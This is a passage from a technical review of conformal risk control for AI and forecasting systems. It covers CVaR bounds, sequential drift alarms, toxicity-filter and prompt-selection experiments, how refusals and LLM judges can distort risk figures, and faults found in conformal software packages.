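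These methods control how often losses exceed VaR but not by how much. *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting* (Ye, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both. It adds a margin to the VaR and CVaR forecasts and defines a loss function that penalizes each breach of the adjusted VaR according to its occurrence and depth. It measures depth relative to the model's predicted gap between VaR and CVaR, so the guarantee applies to this loss function and not to CVaR itself. If the model predicts too large a gap, the loss function understates the depth of breaches.

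The guarantee under dependence adds an error term for how much swapping a calibration day with the test day changes the joint distribution. One price history isn't enough to determine this term. In the online version, the average loss differs from its target by at most 60/T if the cushion never reaches its limits.

On eight exchange rates, the weighted version had breaches on 2.51% of days, against a target of 2.5%. Its forecast score was slightly better than the strongest competitor's, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the weights Ye and colleagues list, the loss is at most 0.1 and is 0 on days without a breach, so its average could not exceed about 0.0025. They report an average of 0.050, which suggests that they used different weights.

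### Alarms when risk exceeds the certified level

A company may prefer to keep its certified threshold fixed and monitor whether the certificate still holds. Repeating an ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for this because the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. If a company tests a safe system every day on new data, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is more than half.

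In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) compute a lower confidence bound on the average loss in deployment, valid at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original average loss plus a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ. The user can also replace the original loss with a fixed limit, such as a certified level.

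With this tolerance, harmless changes rarely cause an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then distorted the images in several ways and tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only shifting and transforming the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although this looks to a person like one of the mildest distortions.

For CVaR, tests often use betting. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, describe a score for each loss:

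score = (L − VaR)₊ / ((1 − β) × (r − VaR))

Here r is the certified CVaR. If the true CVaR is at most r and the VaR is correct, the average score is at most 1. The tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and stakes a small share of it on each score. While the certificate is true, the capital is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

In the running example, 2% of cases have a loss of 0.5, and β is 0.9. Suppose the company has certified a CVaR of 0.2. VaR is 0, so a serious case has a score of 0.5/(0.1 × 0.2) = 25. With a stake of 2%, each harmless case multiplies the capital by 0.98 and each serious case by 1.48. If the share of serious cases rises to 8%, CVaR becomes 0.4, and the capital grows by about 1.3% per case on average, reaching 20 after roughly 230 cases. At β = 0.99, detecting an equivalent doubling of the certified risk would take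 about ten times as many cases.

All 230 cases need ratings. If the company handles a million cases a day and rates 200 of them, the alarm comes after a little over a day and more than 90,000 serious cases. Smaller increases take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for its own method that the expected delay varies inversely with the size of the increase. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) states that an alarm level of 1/δ, here 20, often makes such tests very conservative.

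The delay also depends on when the change occurs. While only 2% of cases are serious, the capital shrinks by about 1.2% per case. If the change comes after 1,000 cases, the capital is so low that the alarm takes about 1,170 more cases instead of 230. The company can reduce this delay by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this weakens the guarantee, which then ensures only that false alarms are at least 1/δ cases apart on average. With δ = 0.05 that is only 20 cases, so the company would need a much smaller δ.

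Finding the right VaR is harder. Suppose the losses change so that 15% of cases have a loss of 0.15 and the rest have none. CVaR is then 0.15, within the certified 0.2, but VaR has risen from 0 to 0.15. A test that still uses a VaR of 0 has an average score of 1.125 and will eventually raise an alarm. This is a false alarm about CVaR, although the bound with a cut-off of 0 has in fact risen above 0.2.

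Wang and Yu prove that a good estimate of VaR is not enough, since any error pushes the average score above 1 when CVaR is exactly at r. They instead track the capital for every plausible VaR and raise an alarm only when the lowest capital is high enough. For independent losses, a calibration sample determines which VaR values are plausible. For financial series, they need a model of how volatility changes over time, so the method is no longer distribution-free.

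Counting the losses above r would avoid VaR, but it can miss severe harm. If 5% of cases exceed r and their loss rises from 0.3 to 1, CVaR at β = 0.9 rises from 0.15 to 0.5 while the count stays the same.

### Faster detection and fewer labels

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet instead on how each new case's prediction error ranks among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bettor can't expect to profit by predicting the next one. They also reweight the earlier cases so that mild changes in the inputs don't cause alarms.

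In tests on three datasets with a 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the weighted method needed 116 to 190 cases on average to detect a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. When both used versions that control only the average time to a false alarm, the difference was much smaller, and on one dataset it disappeared.

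The two methods also differ in what they detect. Prinster and colleagues' method detects a change in the errors even if the change doesn't push the risk above a chosen limit. But its bets are poorly suited to detecting changes in the tail. If 1% of cases become catastrophic, CVaR at β = 0.9 can rise by 0.1, but the average rank moves by only half a percentage point. The first four versions of the paper omitted the main theorem's assumption that each new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues later corrected this, and the assumption holds in the setting they tested.

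All these tests of the loss need true outcomes, which are often scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many automatic ones. Suppose an automatic grader gives 10,000 chatbot answers an average loss of 0.030. On 100 other answers, the grader's average is 0.035 and the human average is 0.025, so the grader's average is 0.010 too high. The corrected estimate is 0.030 − 0.010 = 0.020. This estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, and a good grader makes it more precise than the 100 human ratings alone.

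The method keeps the same kind of false-alarm guarantee, provided that the rated answers are a random sample of current traffic. Zhang and colleagues note that methods without new labels need assumptions about the model's errors that are difficult to check. The guarantee covers the average loss, but a company that fixed the cut-off in advance can apply the method to the surrogate loss to monitor its bound on CVaR.

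## Does the controlled loss measure the harm that matters, and what does control cost?

A CVaR guarantee covers only the loss as scored, so it leaves out any kind of harm the scores miss, however large the calibration set is. A stricter filter threshold also rejects more good answers along with the bad ones.

### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of tail control on a language model. They used Llama 2 7B to generate 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset for testing whether models produce toxic text. After removing low-quality and repetitive responses, they kept at most 32 per prompt. They then filtered the responses by a machine score and defined the loss as the worst human score among those that passed. They used 60% of the prompts to set the filtering threshold and the other 40% to test it, with β at 0.5, 0.75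 and 0.9 and targets from 0.15 to 0.35.

The "human" scores for these responses came from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, not from people. The "machine" scores came from copies of Detoxify that Chen and colleagues retrained on deliberately biased samples, made up of the most and least toxic comments in a larger dataset. Three such copies had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the original. The researchers chose this design because human ratings are expensive, and they call the benchmark semi-synthetic.

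The experiment therefore shows that a filter built from one classifier can limit the scores of another. It did not test human judgement, and two versions of the same classifier probably share errors that a person would notice. One source of error is that Detoxify scored the responses without the prompts, so the reply "Yes, go ahead" gets the same score whether the user asked about a haircut or an overdose.

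### What a poor filter costs

The guarantee does not require the machine score to agree with the human score, because the calibration uses human scores at every threshold. In deployment, the system draws answers until one passes the filter, so a poor filter means more draws. If each answer passes with probability a, the system needs 1/a draws on average, or five when a is 0.2.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the company wants to reduce this to 3% of the answers it delivers. A good filter might achieve this while passing 90% of the harmless answers and 25% of the harmful ones. It would accept 83.5% of all answers, so the chatbot would generate an average of 1.2 answers for each one delivered. A worse filter might reach 3% only at a threshold that passes 36% of the harmless answers and 10% of the harmful ones. It would accept 33.4% of all answers, so the chatbot would generate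 an average of three for each one delivered. If the filter's score were unrelated to harm, 10% of the accepted answers would be harmful at every threshold, and the company could lower the risk only by refusing to answer.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this pattern. As the correlation between the two scores rose from 0.57 to 0.78, the average number of draws fell at all three values of β.

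Acceptance rates also vary between prompts, and the average number of draws depends heavily on the difficult ones. If answers pass with probability 0.9 for half of the prompts and 0.1 for the other half, the average is (1.1 + 10)/2, or about 5.6 draws per prompt. Using the average acceptance rate of 0.5 would give an estimate of only two.

The theorem also doesn't cover a system that draws answers without a limit. In calibration, a prompt's loss is 0 if none of its candidate answers passes. If answers to a prompt pass only 1% of the time, 40 draws will contain no passing answer in 67% of cases, and its loss will be 0. A system that keeps drawing will eventually deliver an answer to that prompt, and the answer may be harmful. The company can avoid this by using the same number of draws and the same quality checks as in calibration, and declining to reply if nothing passes.

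In another respect, the loss is stricter than it needs to be. A user sees one answer, but the loss is the worst score among all the answers that pass the filter. If 20 answers pass and each independently has a 3% chance of being harmful, at least one is harmful 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues use the worst score so that the guarantee holds whichever accepted answer the system picks. Scoring only the first answer that passes would be closer to the user's experience, but their proof requires a loss that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. This loss could rise, because removing a harmless answer might leave a harmful one first.

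### When refusals count as harmless

A system that never answers has a loss of 0 in every case and passes any test of this kind. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) gives a similar example from a test that controlled the average loss. A language model translated written instructions for a vehicle into formal requirements, and other software either built a controller that met them or abstained. The loss was 1 if the system issued a controller whose requirements did not ensure what the user wanted, and 0 if it abstained. When calibrated to a target loss of 0.10, the system abstained on every request, but it issued a controller for 84.55% of the test requests when the target was 0.15.

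At this second target, 13.49% of all requests produced a controller that counted as wrong. That is 16% of the controllers issued, which is above the 15% target. The guarantee still held because it limits the probability that a request produces a wrong controller. Someone who has received a controller would want to know the 16% figure.

Refusals dilute CVaR in the same way. If a chatbot answers half of its prompts, the worst 10% of all prompts are the worst 20% of the answered ones. CVaR at β = 0.9 can then be 0.2 over all prompts but 0.4 over the answers that users receive.

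A forecast can also have a low tail risk because it is uninformative. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) tests models that predict whether a borrower will default, using the squared error of the predicted probability as the loss. A constant forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so its CVaR is 0.25 at every tail level. Trained models had an average loss of about 0.14 but a CVaR of about 0.85 at β = 0.95. A lender who looked only at CVaR would choose the constant forecast, which cannot distinguish borrowers who will default from those who will repay.

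In medicine or emergency advice, a refusal can cause harm, for example if someone asks whether chest pain needs an ambulance and gets no reply. Giving refusals a loss above 0 helps only if that loss is high enough. If every refusal has a loss of 0.05 and the target is 0.2, a system that refuses everything has a CVaR of 0.05 and still meets the target.

Suppose instead that 3% of prompts are emergencies and refusing one has a loss of 1. Refusing everything then gives a CVaR of 0.3 at β = 0.9, which exceeds a target of 0.2. But the company no longer has a setting it knows is safe, and a stricter filter can raise the loss. It has to test each threshold separately and divide δ among them, as in the MS-COCO experiment, and it may find that no threshold passes.

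A simpler way to keep the filter useful is for the company to require it to answer at least 80% of prompts as well as meet the CVaR target. Counting answers takes no human ratings, so a large sample costs little. If the chosen filter answers 8,500 of 10,000 new prompts, its long-run answer rate is at least 84% with 95% confidence. Because emergency questions are only 3% of prompts, a filter could refuse all of them and still meet the overall minimum, so they need a separate one.

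A system can also pass difficult cases to a person. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a control layer that uses a single score to decide whether to release an answer, abstain or escalate. Escalation keeps the service useful if staff have time to respond, but control then takes up some of that time.

### Choosing a prompt for chat, code and medical summaries

Prompt Risk Control, by Zollo and colleagues, tests candidate system prompts instead of filtering answers. It keeps the prompts whose risk bound meets the target and lets the user pick the most useful of them. Besides the test on provocative prompts described earlier, the paper applies the method to three tasks, each with a different risk measure.

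The chatbot experiment compared 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries, with replies from the 11-billion-parameter model Flan-T5-XXL. Detoxify scored toxicity and another model scored helpfulness. A prompt passed if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of replies had a toxicity of at most 0.05. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score failed. With that prompt, the reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity told a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. With the most helpful prompt that passed, the model refused the same request. The requirement limits VaR, so it does not restrict how toxic the remaining 7.5% of replies can be.

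The coding test used CodeLlama-7b and bounded the average loss of a single prompt from 500 programming problems. The loss was 0 if at least one of ten generated programs passed all the unit tests, and 1 otherwise. This loss suits a user who can run the tests and discard the failures. It gives little information about the risk to a user who runs the first program, and it doesn't measure the damage a faulty program might do.

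For summaries of patients' questions, Zollo and colleagues used a 40-billion-parameter version of the Falcon model and 500 examples. They required a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33. This coefficient measures how unequally the losses fall on different cases, so it would be 0 if every summary were equally bad. They also chose the final prompt by its average ROUGE-L score, which guards against uniformly bad summaries. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary written by a person, so a summary that reverses a patient's meaning by dropping the word "not" can still score well.

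### Polyps, batteries and robots

Yeh and colleagues tested their methods on images of gut polyps and on battery trading. The polyp test controlled the average share of polyp pixels missed, not CVaR, so a target of 10% would allow the system to miss one polyp in ten completely.

The test also shows that a strict target can produce many false positives. When the researchers set the threshold after training so that at most 1% of polyp pixels were missed, the false-positive rate reached 80%. An image with that many of its healthy pixels marked as suspicious is of little use to a doctor. Training the model together with its threshold reduced false positives by 23–42% on average, depending on the target, while keeping the share of missed pixels within its limit.

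In the battery test, the average CVaR over ten runs with different random seeds did stay below every target. A model forecast electricity prices for the next 24 hours, and an optimiser scheduled charging and discharging. The threshold λ scaled all the trades up or down, and the loss was the money lost in a day. The table gives the average daily gain, which is profit minus penalties for wear and for leaving the battery too full or too empty.

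| CVaR target | β = 0.9 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 35.6 | 21.5 | 9.0 |

Halving the tail from 10% to 5% halved the gain at the two lower targets because the method allows about half as much trading, which shrinks profits along with losses. Training the forecasting model together with the threshold raised the average gain by between 7.2% and 22.6%, so part of the lost gain came from setting the threshold after training. Yeh and colleagues took the maximum loss, 100 at full trading, from their training and validation data. A price spike could cause a larger loss, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

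*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) simulates a vehicle avoiding obstacles. Spectral risk measures, which include CVaR, are weighted averages of quantiles in which worse outcomes never get less weight. The loss is the error in an obstacle's predicted position minus a safety buffer, and calibration sets the buffer's size.

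In 1,000 simulated runs, an obstacle moved towards the vehicle, and the prediction model was wrong by half a metre in each direction. A standard planner that relied on this model broke the risk limit in 52.9% of runs and avoided the obstacle in 67.5%. With the calibrated buffer, the vehicle broke the limit in 6.0% of runs and avoided the obstacle in every run. The comparison favours the new method because only the new method had calibration data, 1,000 cases that revealed the model's error. The vehicle could still break the limit in some runs because the guarantee is an average over all obstacle paths.

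Control here reduces the space the vehicle can use. In a second test, with stationary obstacles two metres in radius, the buffer for CVaR was 2.25 metres, so the vehicle had to treat each obstacle as more than twice as wide as it was. Such a buffer is harmless in an open field, but it could leave no path through a narrow street.

All of these results come from stored datasets or simulations, not from use with real patients, customers or power markets. Eom and Ersal leave hardware tests to future work, and the approval procedure for AI agents by Chatrath and colleagues is a proposal. The evidence shows that the methods can meet numerical targets on benchmarks, where every case has a label, but not that they have reduced harm in a working service.

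### Mistaken and missing labels

Small labeling errors can distort CVaR substantially. If reviewers mark 1% of all cases as harmless when they are catastrophic, the true CVaR at β = 0.9 can be 0.1 higher than the recorded one. A distribution shift that affects 1% of cases can create a gap of the same size.

Random errors that cancel on average have the opposite effect. If every case has a true loss of 0.5 and raters record 0 or 1 with equal probability, the recorded CVaR at β = 0.9 is 1, twice the true value. The bound is then too cautious but still valid. However, errors cannot cancel at the top of the scale, because any error in scoring a case with a true loss of 1 lowers its score. Averaging several raters reduces random error, but it can also hide harm. If one rater in ten recognises a threat that the others miss, the average score may be only 0.1.

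Some losses are never labeled. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that does not learn what happened to patients who later went elsewhere for care. If those patients fared worse, collecting more records in the same way will not reveal it. The true CVaR could then lie anywhere in a range that does not shrink to a point as the sample grows.

To calculate the range, the user has to assume a limit on how much the hidden outcomes differ from the observed ones. Mansouri's method limits the ratio of their odds. If half of the observed borrowers with certain features defaulted, a limit of 2 allows the default rate among similar hidden borrowers to be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The data cannot determine the right limit, so the user has to choose it using other knowledge.

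Mansouri applied this to 390,644 loan applications from 2012, of which only 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. One of three prediction models had the lowest CVaR at β = 0.95 among the issued loans (0.661) but the highest estimated CVaR among all applicants (0.813), even assuming that similar applicants would have repaid equally often. The estimate relies on extrapolation, because none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 had received a loan.

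Recovering a few well-chosen labels can narrow the range. The most useful labels to recover are for cases whose outcome is uncertain and would greatly change the loss above the tail cut-off. In a test on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes by this rule removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed cut-off, compared with 16% for a random choice.

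A chatbot company faces the same problem if it learns about harm from user complaints, because nobody complains about an answer that the filter withheld. It can avoid this by having people rate a random sample of draft answers, including the withheld ones.

### A few trusted labels and many automatic ones

Zhang and colleagues' monitoring method uses a few true labels to correct the average of many automatic ones. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of correction for CVaR and other averages of quantiles. Suppose 100 answers have a CVaR of 0.30 when people rate them and 0.22 when an automatic grader does. On 10,000 other answers, the grader's CVaR is 0.25. The corrected estimate is 0.25 + (0.30 − 0.22) = 0.33.

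The method can also give the grader less weight. With a weight of one half, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.25 + (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.22) = 0.315. QuEst uses the weight that should give the most precise estimate, which is close to zero when the grader's scores are unrelated to the human ones. In a test on gene activity, where the target was the average of the highest 20% of values, combining 100 real measurements with 2,000 predictions gave about half the error of using the measurements alone.

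QuEst's toxicity test used scores from language models instead of human labels. Llama-3.1-70B produced the trusted scores, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B produced the less trusted ones. The test estimated the average toxicity of the worst 25% of responses from each of eight chatbots. Combining the two sets of scores gave more accurate estimates and rankings of the chatbots than using a small number of trusted scores alone. The improvement was generally larger where the two sets of scores agreed more closely.

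QuEst's confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is doubtful for small tails. With 100 trusted labels and β = 0.9, the trusted part of the estimate depends on only ten answers. The correction cannot account for a rare harm that the grader misses if none of the 100 answers shows it. QuEst estimates the risk of a given system but does not set a threshold, so a company would need a further step to control the risk.

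### When a model is the judge

If a language model judge supplies all the losses, the guarantee limits only the judge's scores. *SCOPE* (2026) warns that errors by such judges can distort rankings and encourage developers to exploit a fixed judge's weaknesses. A company that keeps adjusting its chatbot to improve one judge's scores may therefore lower the certified CVaR without reducing the harm.

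Several methods let the judge abstain when its confidence is low. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that a confidence threshold chosen by hand gives no formal guarantee on the error rate among accepted verdicts. SCOPE calibrates the threshold against human preferences to keep that error rate below a target. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) describes a method that can pass the comparisons on which the judge abstains to human reviewers. The judge then makes fewer mistakes because it decides fewer cases.

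These guarantees concern agreement with people, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) cautions against reading them as certificates of correctness. They also protect only weakly against tail losses. If a judge makes mistakes in 5% of cases, each time by scoring a catastrophe as harmless, the true CVaR at β = 0.9 is up to 0.5 higher than the CVaR computed from the judge's scores. To keep this gap below 0.05, the company would have to show that such mistakes occur in fewer than 0.5% of cases. By the rule of three, human reviewers would have to check about 600 random cases and find no such mistake.

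## Which errors of procedure and software void the guarantee?

All the guarantees depend on the team following the procedure exactly and on its software computing the right formula. If there is a mistake in either, the program usually still prints a threshold and a confidence level, so the output doesn't show the error.

### Using the calibration cases twice

Suppose the company finds 20 harmful answers among its 1,000 calibration cases and retrains its risk score on them. The new score rates those 20 answers as dangerous, so the filter withholds them and the calibration losses fall to 0. Similar answers to new prompts may still get through. The calibration cases have become training data, so a new case is no longer exchangeable with them. To restore the guarantee, the company has to calibrate again on cases that weren't used to build the score.

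The constant t in the method of Yeh and colleagues can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a filter fails in 10% of cases with a loss of 1, so its CVaR at β = 0.9 is 1. With 100 calibration cases, the conformal figure averages 1.09 for t = 0 and is always 1 for t = 1. Either choice is valid if the company makes it in advance. But if it computes both and uses the lower one, the average drops to 0.92, below the true CVaR. The company can avoid this by choosing t from other data or by always setting it to 0.

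The company also has to choose α before it sees the results. Suppose it searches for a threshold at four targets, with δ = 0.05 each time, and then installs whichever threshold seems to offer the best trade-off. Each of the four thresholds can be too risky for 5% of calibration sets, so the chosen one can be too risky for up to 20%. If the company instead computes a single bound on a system it fixed beforehand, and the bound is 0.23, it may report that bound at the original confidence level even though its target was 0.2. But raising the target to 0.25 afterwards would make the test meaningless, because the company would already know that the system passes.

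Under READY, Chatrath and colleagues' approval procedure for AI agents, a company must fix the loss, the tail level, the tolerated CVaR and the confidence level before it looks at the test results. It uses one part of the data to choose a rule for sending cases to human reviewers, freezes the rule and tests it on the rest. If the company changes the rule after seeing the test results, it needs a new test set.

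In Chatrath and colleagues' case study, only 46% of the rules passed the test when they were chosen to just meet the reliability target on the first half of the data. With a margin of five percentage points above the target, 95% passed. The researchers say the margin absorbs selection bias, which arises because a rule chosen for its good results owes some of them to luck. Selection bias is probably only part of the explanation. The test requires a lower confidence bound above the target, so a rule whose true reliability equals the target will nearly always fail, however the company chose it. For example, the agent GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% against a target of 76%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%.

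### Trying many thresholds or prompts

Suppose a company tests 100 system prompts that are all slightly too risky, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one prompt passes would be 99.4%. Tests that share calibration cases are not independent, but the chance of at least one false pass can still be far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests. The probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the tests' individual error probabilities, so 100 tests at 0.0005 each have a combined error probability of at most 0.05, even if the tests are dependent. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. To certify a CVaR of 0.2 at β = 0.9, the company needs about 150 harmless cases for one prompt and about 380 for each of 100 prompts, though it can test all the prompts on the same cases.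 It could also choose a prompt on one set of cases and test only that prompt on a separate set, with the full δ.

If the loss never falls as λ increases, the company does not need to correct for testing several thresholds. It can test them in order from the most cautious, each at the full δ, as in the L-statistic method, because only the test of the first unsafe threshold can cause an error.

The company must stop its search at the first threshold whose upper bound is not below the target, α. Suppose the bounds at four successive thresholds are 0.12, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.19, and α is 0.2. The search selects the second threshold, although the fourth also has a bound below α. The documentation of MAPIE, a widely used Python package for conformal prediction, includes the condition that the bound must be below α at the chosen threshold and at every more cautious one.

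For a finite list, the argument needs only an order fixed in advance. The company could therefore rank its 100 prompts on separate data and test them in that order without a correction. It might stop at a bad prompt and miss good ones further down. With a rising loss, stopping at the first unsafe threshold misses no safe ones, because every later threshold is unsafe too.

### Losses that can fall as the filter loosens

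Conformal risk control takes the least cautious threshold that passes, even if stricter ones fail. If the loss can fall as λ rises, a threshold may pass by luck. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) study how this depends on the number of thresholds. In their example, the loss is 0 at the most cautious threshold. At every other threshold it is 0 or 1, independently of the losses at the others.

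Suppose all those other thresholds have a true risk of 0.3, the target is 0.2 and there are 100 calibration cases. Each unsafe threshold has a 0.9% chance of passing by luck. With 100 unsafe thresholds, the procedure selects one 59% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.18, still within the target. With 500, it selects one 99% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.30. If the company had 1,000 calibration cases, a lucky pass would be so unlikely that even 500 unsafe thresholds would cause no problem.

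For m thresholds, n independent cases and losses from 0 to B, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

D = B√(ln(2m) / (2n)) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m)))

With 100 thresholds, 1,000 cases and B = 1, D is 0.056. A company with a target of 0.2 can therefore run the usual procedure with a target of 0.144, provided the most cautious threshold has an expected loss of at most 0.144. The guarantee is marginal. Aldirawi and colleagues show that, in general, the excess can't shrink at a faster rate for this selection rule.

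The correction is large for CVaR. With t = 0 and β = 0.9, the transformed loss can reach 10, so D is 0.56 and no useful target remains. Reducing D to 0.056 takes 100,000 cases. A company with less data can replace each case's loss with its largest loss at this threshold or any more cautious one. The new loss never falls as λ rises and is never below the real one, so the ordinary procedure is valid again, though often stricter than necessary.

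### A thousand images from fifty patients

When a hospital calibrates on 1,000 images, 20 from each of 50 patients, the images aren't independent, because a patient with unusual anatomy may cause errors in all 20. In the extreme case, either all of a patient's images fail or none do, so the hospital has only 50 independent outcomes. If no image fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then 5.8%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent images would give. With a loss of 1 per failure, the bound on CVaR at β = 0.9 is 0.58 instead of 0.03.

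Weaker dependence also reduces precision. With 20 images per patient and a correlation of 0.2 between the losses of any two images from the same patient, the average loss over 1,000 images is only as precise as the average over 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 208, independent images.

The simplest solution is to use one randomly chosen image per patient, but this discards most of the data. Averaging the losses of each patient's images keeps the data but changes the target, because a patient with one missed tumour and 19 perfect images then has a loss of only 0.05. The hospital can avoid this by fixing t and computing the transformed loss for every image before averaging within each patient. If each patient has the same number of images, a bound on the mean of the 50 averages is still a bound on CVaR over images.

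The same applies to several answers to one prompt or several conversations with one user. Chatrath and colleagues treat an agent's repeated runs on the same task as one case, and they resample whole groups when cases are grouped by patient or customer.

### Bootstrap bounds on CVaR

READY bounds CVaR with a resampling method called the bootstrap. The software draws cases at random from the test set, with replacement, to form a new sample of the same size. It computes the CVaR of that sample, repeats this many times and takes a high percentile of the results as the upper bound. In the running example, with 20 serious cases out of 1,000, the 95th percentile is about 0.14, slightly below the proven bound of 0.153.

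The bootstrap works for any risk measure and for grouped data, but it is only approximate, and it is inaccurate when few cases lie in the tail. The READY case study had 375 test cases, so at β = 0.99 the tail would contain fewer than four of them. Like the L-statistic method, the bootstrap gives an upper bound of 0 for a sample without harm. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 0.1% of cases and no other harm would produce a harmless sample of 375 cases 69% of the time, although its CVaR at β = 0.99 is 0.1. The binomial limit for that sample is 0.8.

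Chatrath and colleagues recognise this weakness. They recommend reporting how many cases contribute to the tail estimate, and giving a verdict of insufficient evidence if there are too few for a precise bound. The count is essential because a bootstrap bound of 0 looks perfectly precise. If the cases are independent, a company can avoid the problem by using a bound with a finite-sample proof.

### An audit of conformal software

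Errors can also come from the software. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, tested 13 Python and R packages on artificial data for which the guarantees must hold. He read five of them module by module: MAPIE, crepes, PUNCC, TorchCP and conformal-tights. The other eight were statsforecast, mlforecast, Darts, venn-abers, online-cp, ts-bootstrap and two packages both named conformalforecast, one for Python and one for R. He used the releases current between 20 and 25 November 2026.

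Manokhin found about 30 faults. Fifteen lowered coverage or made a risk bound too low without any error message or warning. He publishes a competing package, so he has an interest in the result, but others can check it. For the five libraries he read closely, he traced each fault to a line of code and reproduced it with a script that uses only the package concerned.

The basic split conformal routines of MAPIE, crepes, PUNCC and TorchCP met their coverage targets in every test, and MAPIE's conformal risk control also worked as documented. The faults were mostly in optional settings, newer modules and methods for time series. The table gives examples of faults that broke validity.

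| Package | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| statsforecast, mlforecast | By default, intervals use only two past errors and no finite-sample correction | 63–65% coverage instead of 90% |
| TorchCP | One classification score differs between calibration and prediction | 36% or 2.5% coverage instead of 90%, depending on the model's accuracy |
| PUNCC | Prediction sets can't have more labels than there are cases in the call | 45% coverage instead of 90% for single cases |
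| crepes | One option counts each calibration case as its own neighbour when estimating its difficulty | 83.6% coverage instead of 90% with five neighbours |
| conformal-tights | No conformal correction below 1,414 training cases | 80.6% coverage instead of 90% with 300 cases |
| MAPIE | Adaptive conformal inference keeps its nominal error rate between 0 and 1 | 14–33% errors instead of 10% on drifting data |

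The crepes fault is a hidden form of data reuse, because a case's own error enters the estimate used to judge it. The MAPIE fault is hard to notice because it has little effect on data without drift, where the error rate was 10.1%. The guarantee for arbitrary sequences requires every miss to change the nominal rate by a full step, even if this takes the rate below 0.

Other faults only reduced efficiency. MAPIE's default correction for multiple tests, the Holm procedure (a refinement of Bonferroni), stopped at any undefined value and so returned no threshold in 161 of 300 runs, while plain Bonferroni returned one in every run. TorchCP's weighted method for covariate shift matched weights to the wrong scores, which made its prediction sets 41–62% larger than with correct weights. Its coverage in these tests was still above 98%, so the sets were valid but less informative.

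The R-universe release notes for *predictset* (Coverdale, 2026), an R package of conformal methods, list six corrected defects. One was a sign error in an online update, which made the next interval narrower after a miss instead of wider. Coverage fell to 60.5% when the target was 90%. The package had also given groups with fewer than three calibration cases the threshold for the whole population, which removed the guarantee for those groups.

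### The fault in MAPIE's risk bound

One of the MAPIE faults affects risk-controlling prediction sets, the 2021 method for keeping the mean loss below α with high probability. MAPIE's default bound for this method uses betting, as the alarms described earlier do. For each possible value of the true risk, the software bets against that value as it goes through the calibration cases, and rules it out if the imaginary capital ever exceeds 1/δ.

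The source code of an older MAPIE release also contains the error that Manokhin found in version 1.6.0. To save memory, the software processes the cases in two halves, starting the capital at 1 in each. It finds the highest capital in each half and in effect multiplies the two peaks. Suppose the capital rises to 4, falls back to 1 by halfway and rises to 4 again. Its true peak is 4, but the software computes 16. At δ = 0.1 the limit is 10, so the software wrongly rules out a risk value that may be true.

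In Manokhin's tests, the resulting bound was below the true risk in up to 19.7% of runs, when it should be in at most 10%. An outside contributor had already described the fault in a pull request, but the project closed it without adopting the proposed change. Version 1.6.0, the latest release as of late November 2026, still contained the fault. Users of that version can switch to the Hoeffding or Bernstein bound, both of which passed the audit.

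Another error is applying a correct formula to losses on the wrong scale. The Hoeffding margin in MAPIE's code, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), is valid for losses between 0 and 1. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, it is 0.039. If a team applies it unchanged to the transformed CVaR loss with t = 0 and β = 0.9, which ranges from 0 to 10, the margin is ten times too small. Dividing both the transformed losses and the target by 10 corrects this.

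### A simulation test

A team can look for many of these errors before it trusts its own code. It needs artificial data for which it knows the true answer:

1. Choose a loss distribution for which the true CVaR is known at every threshold. Make some thresholds slightly too risky, because an error can't show up if every choice is safe.
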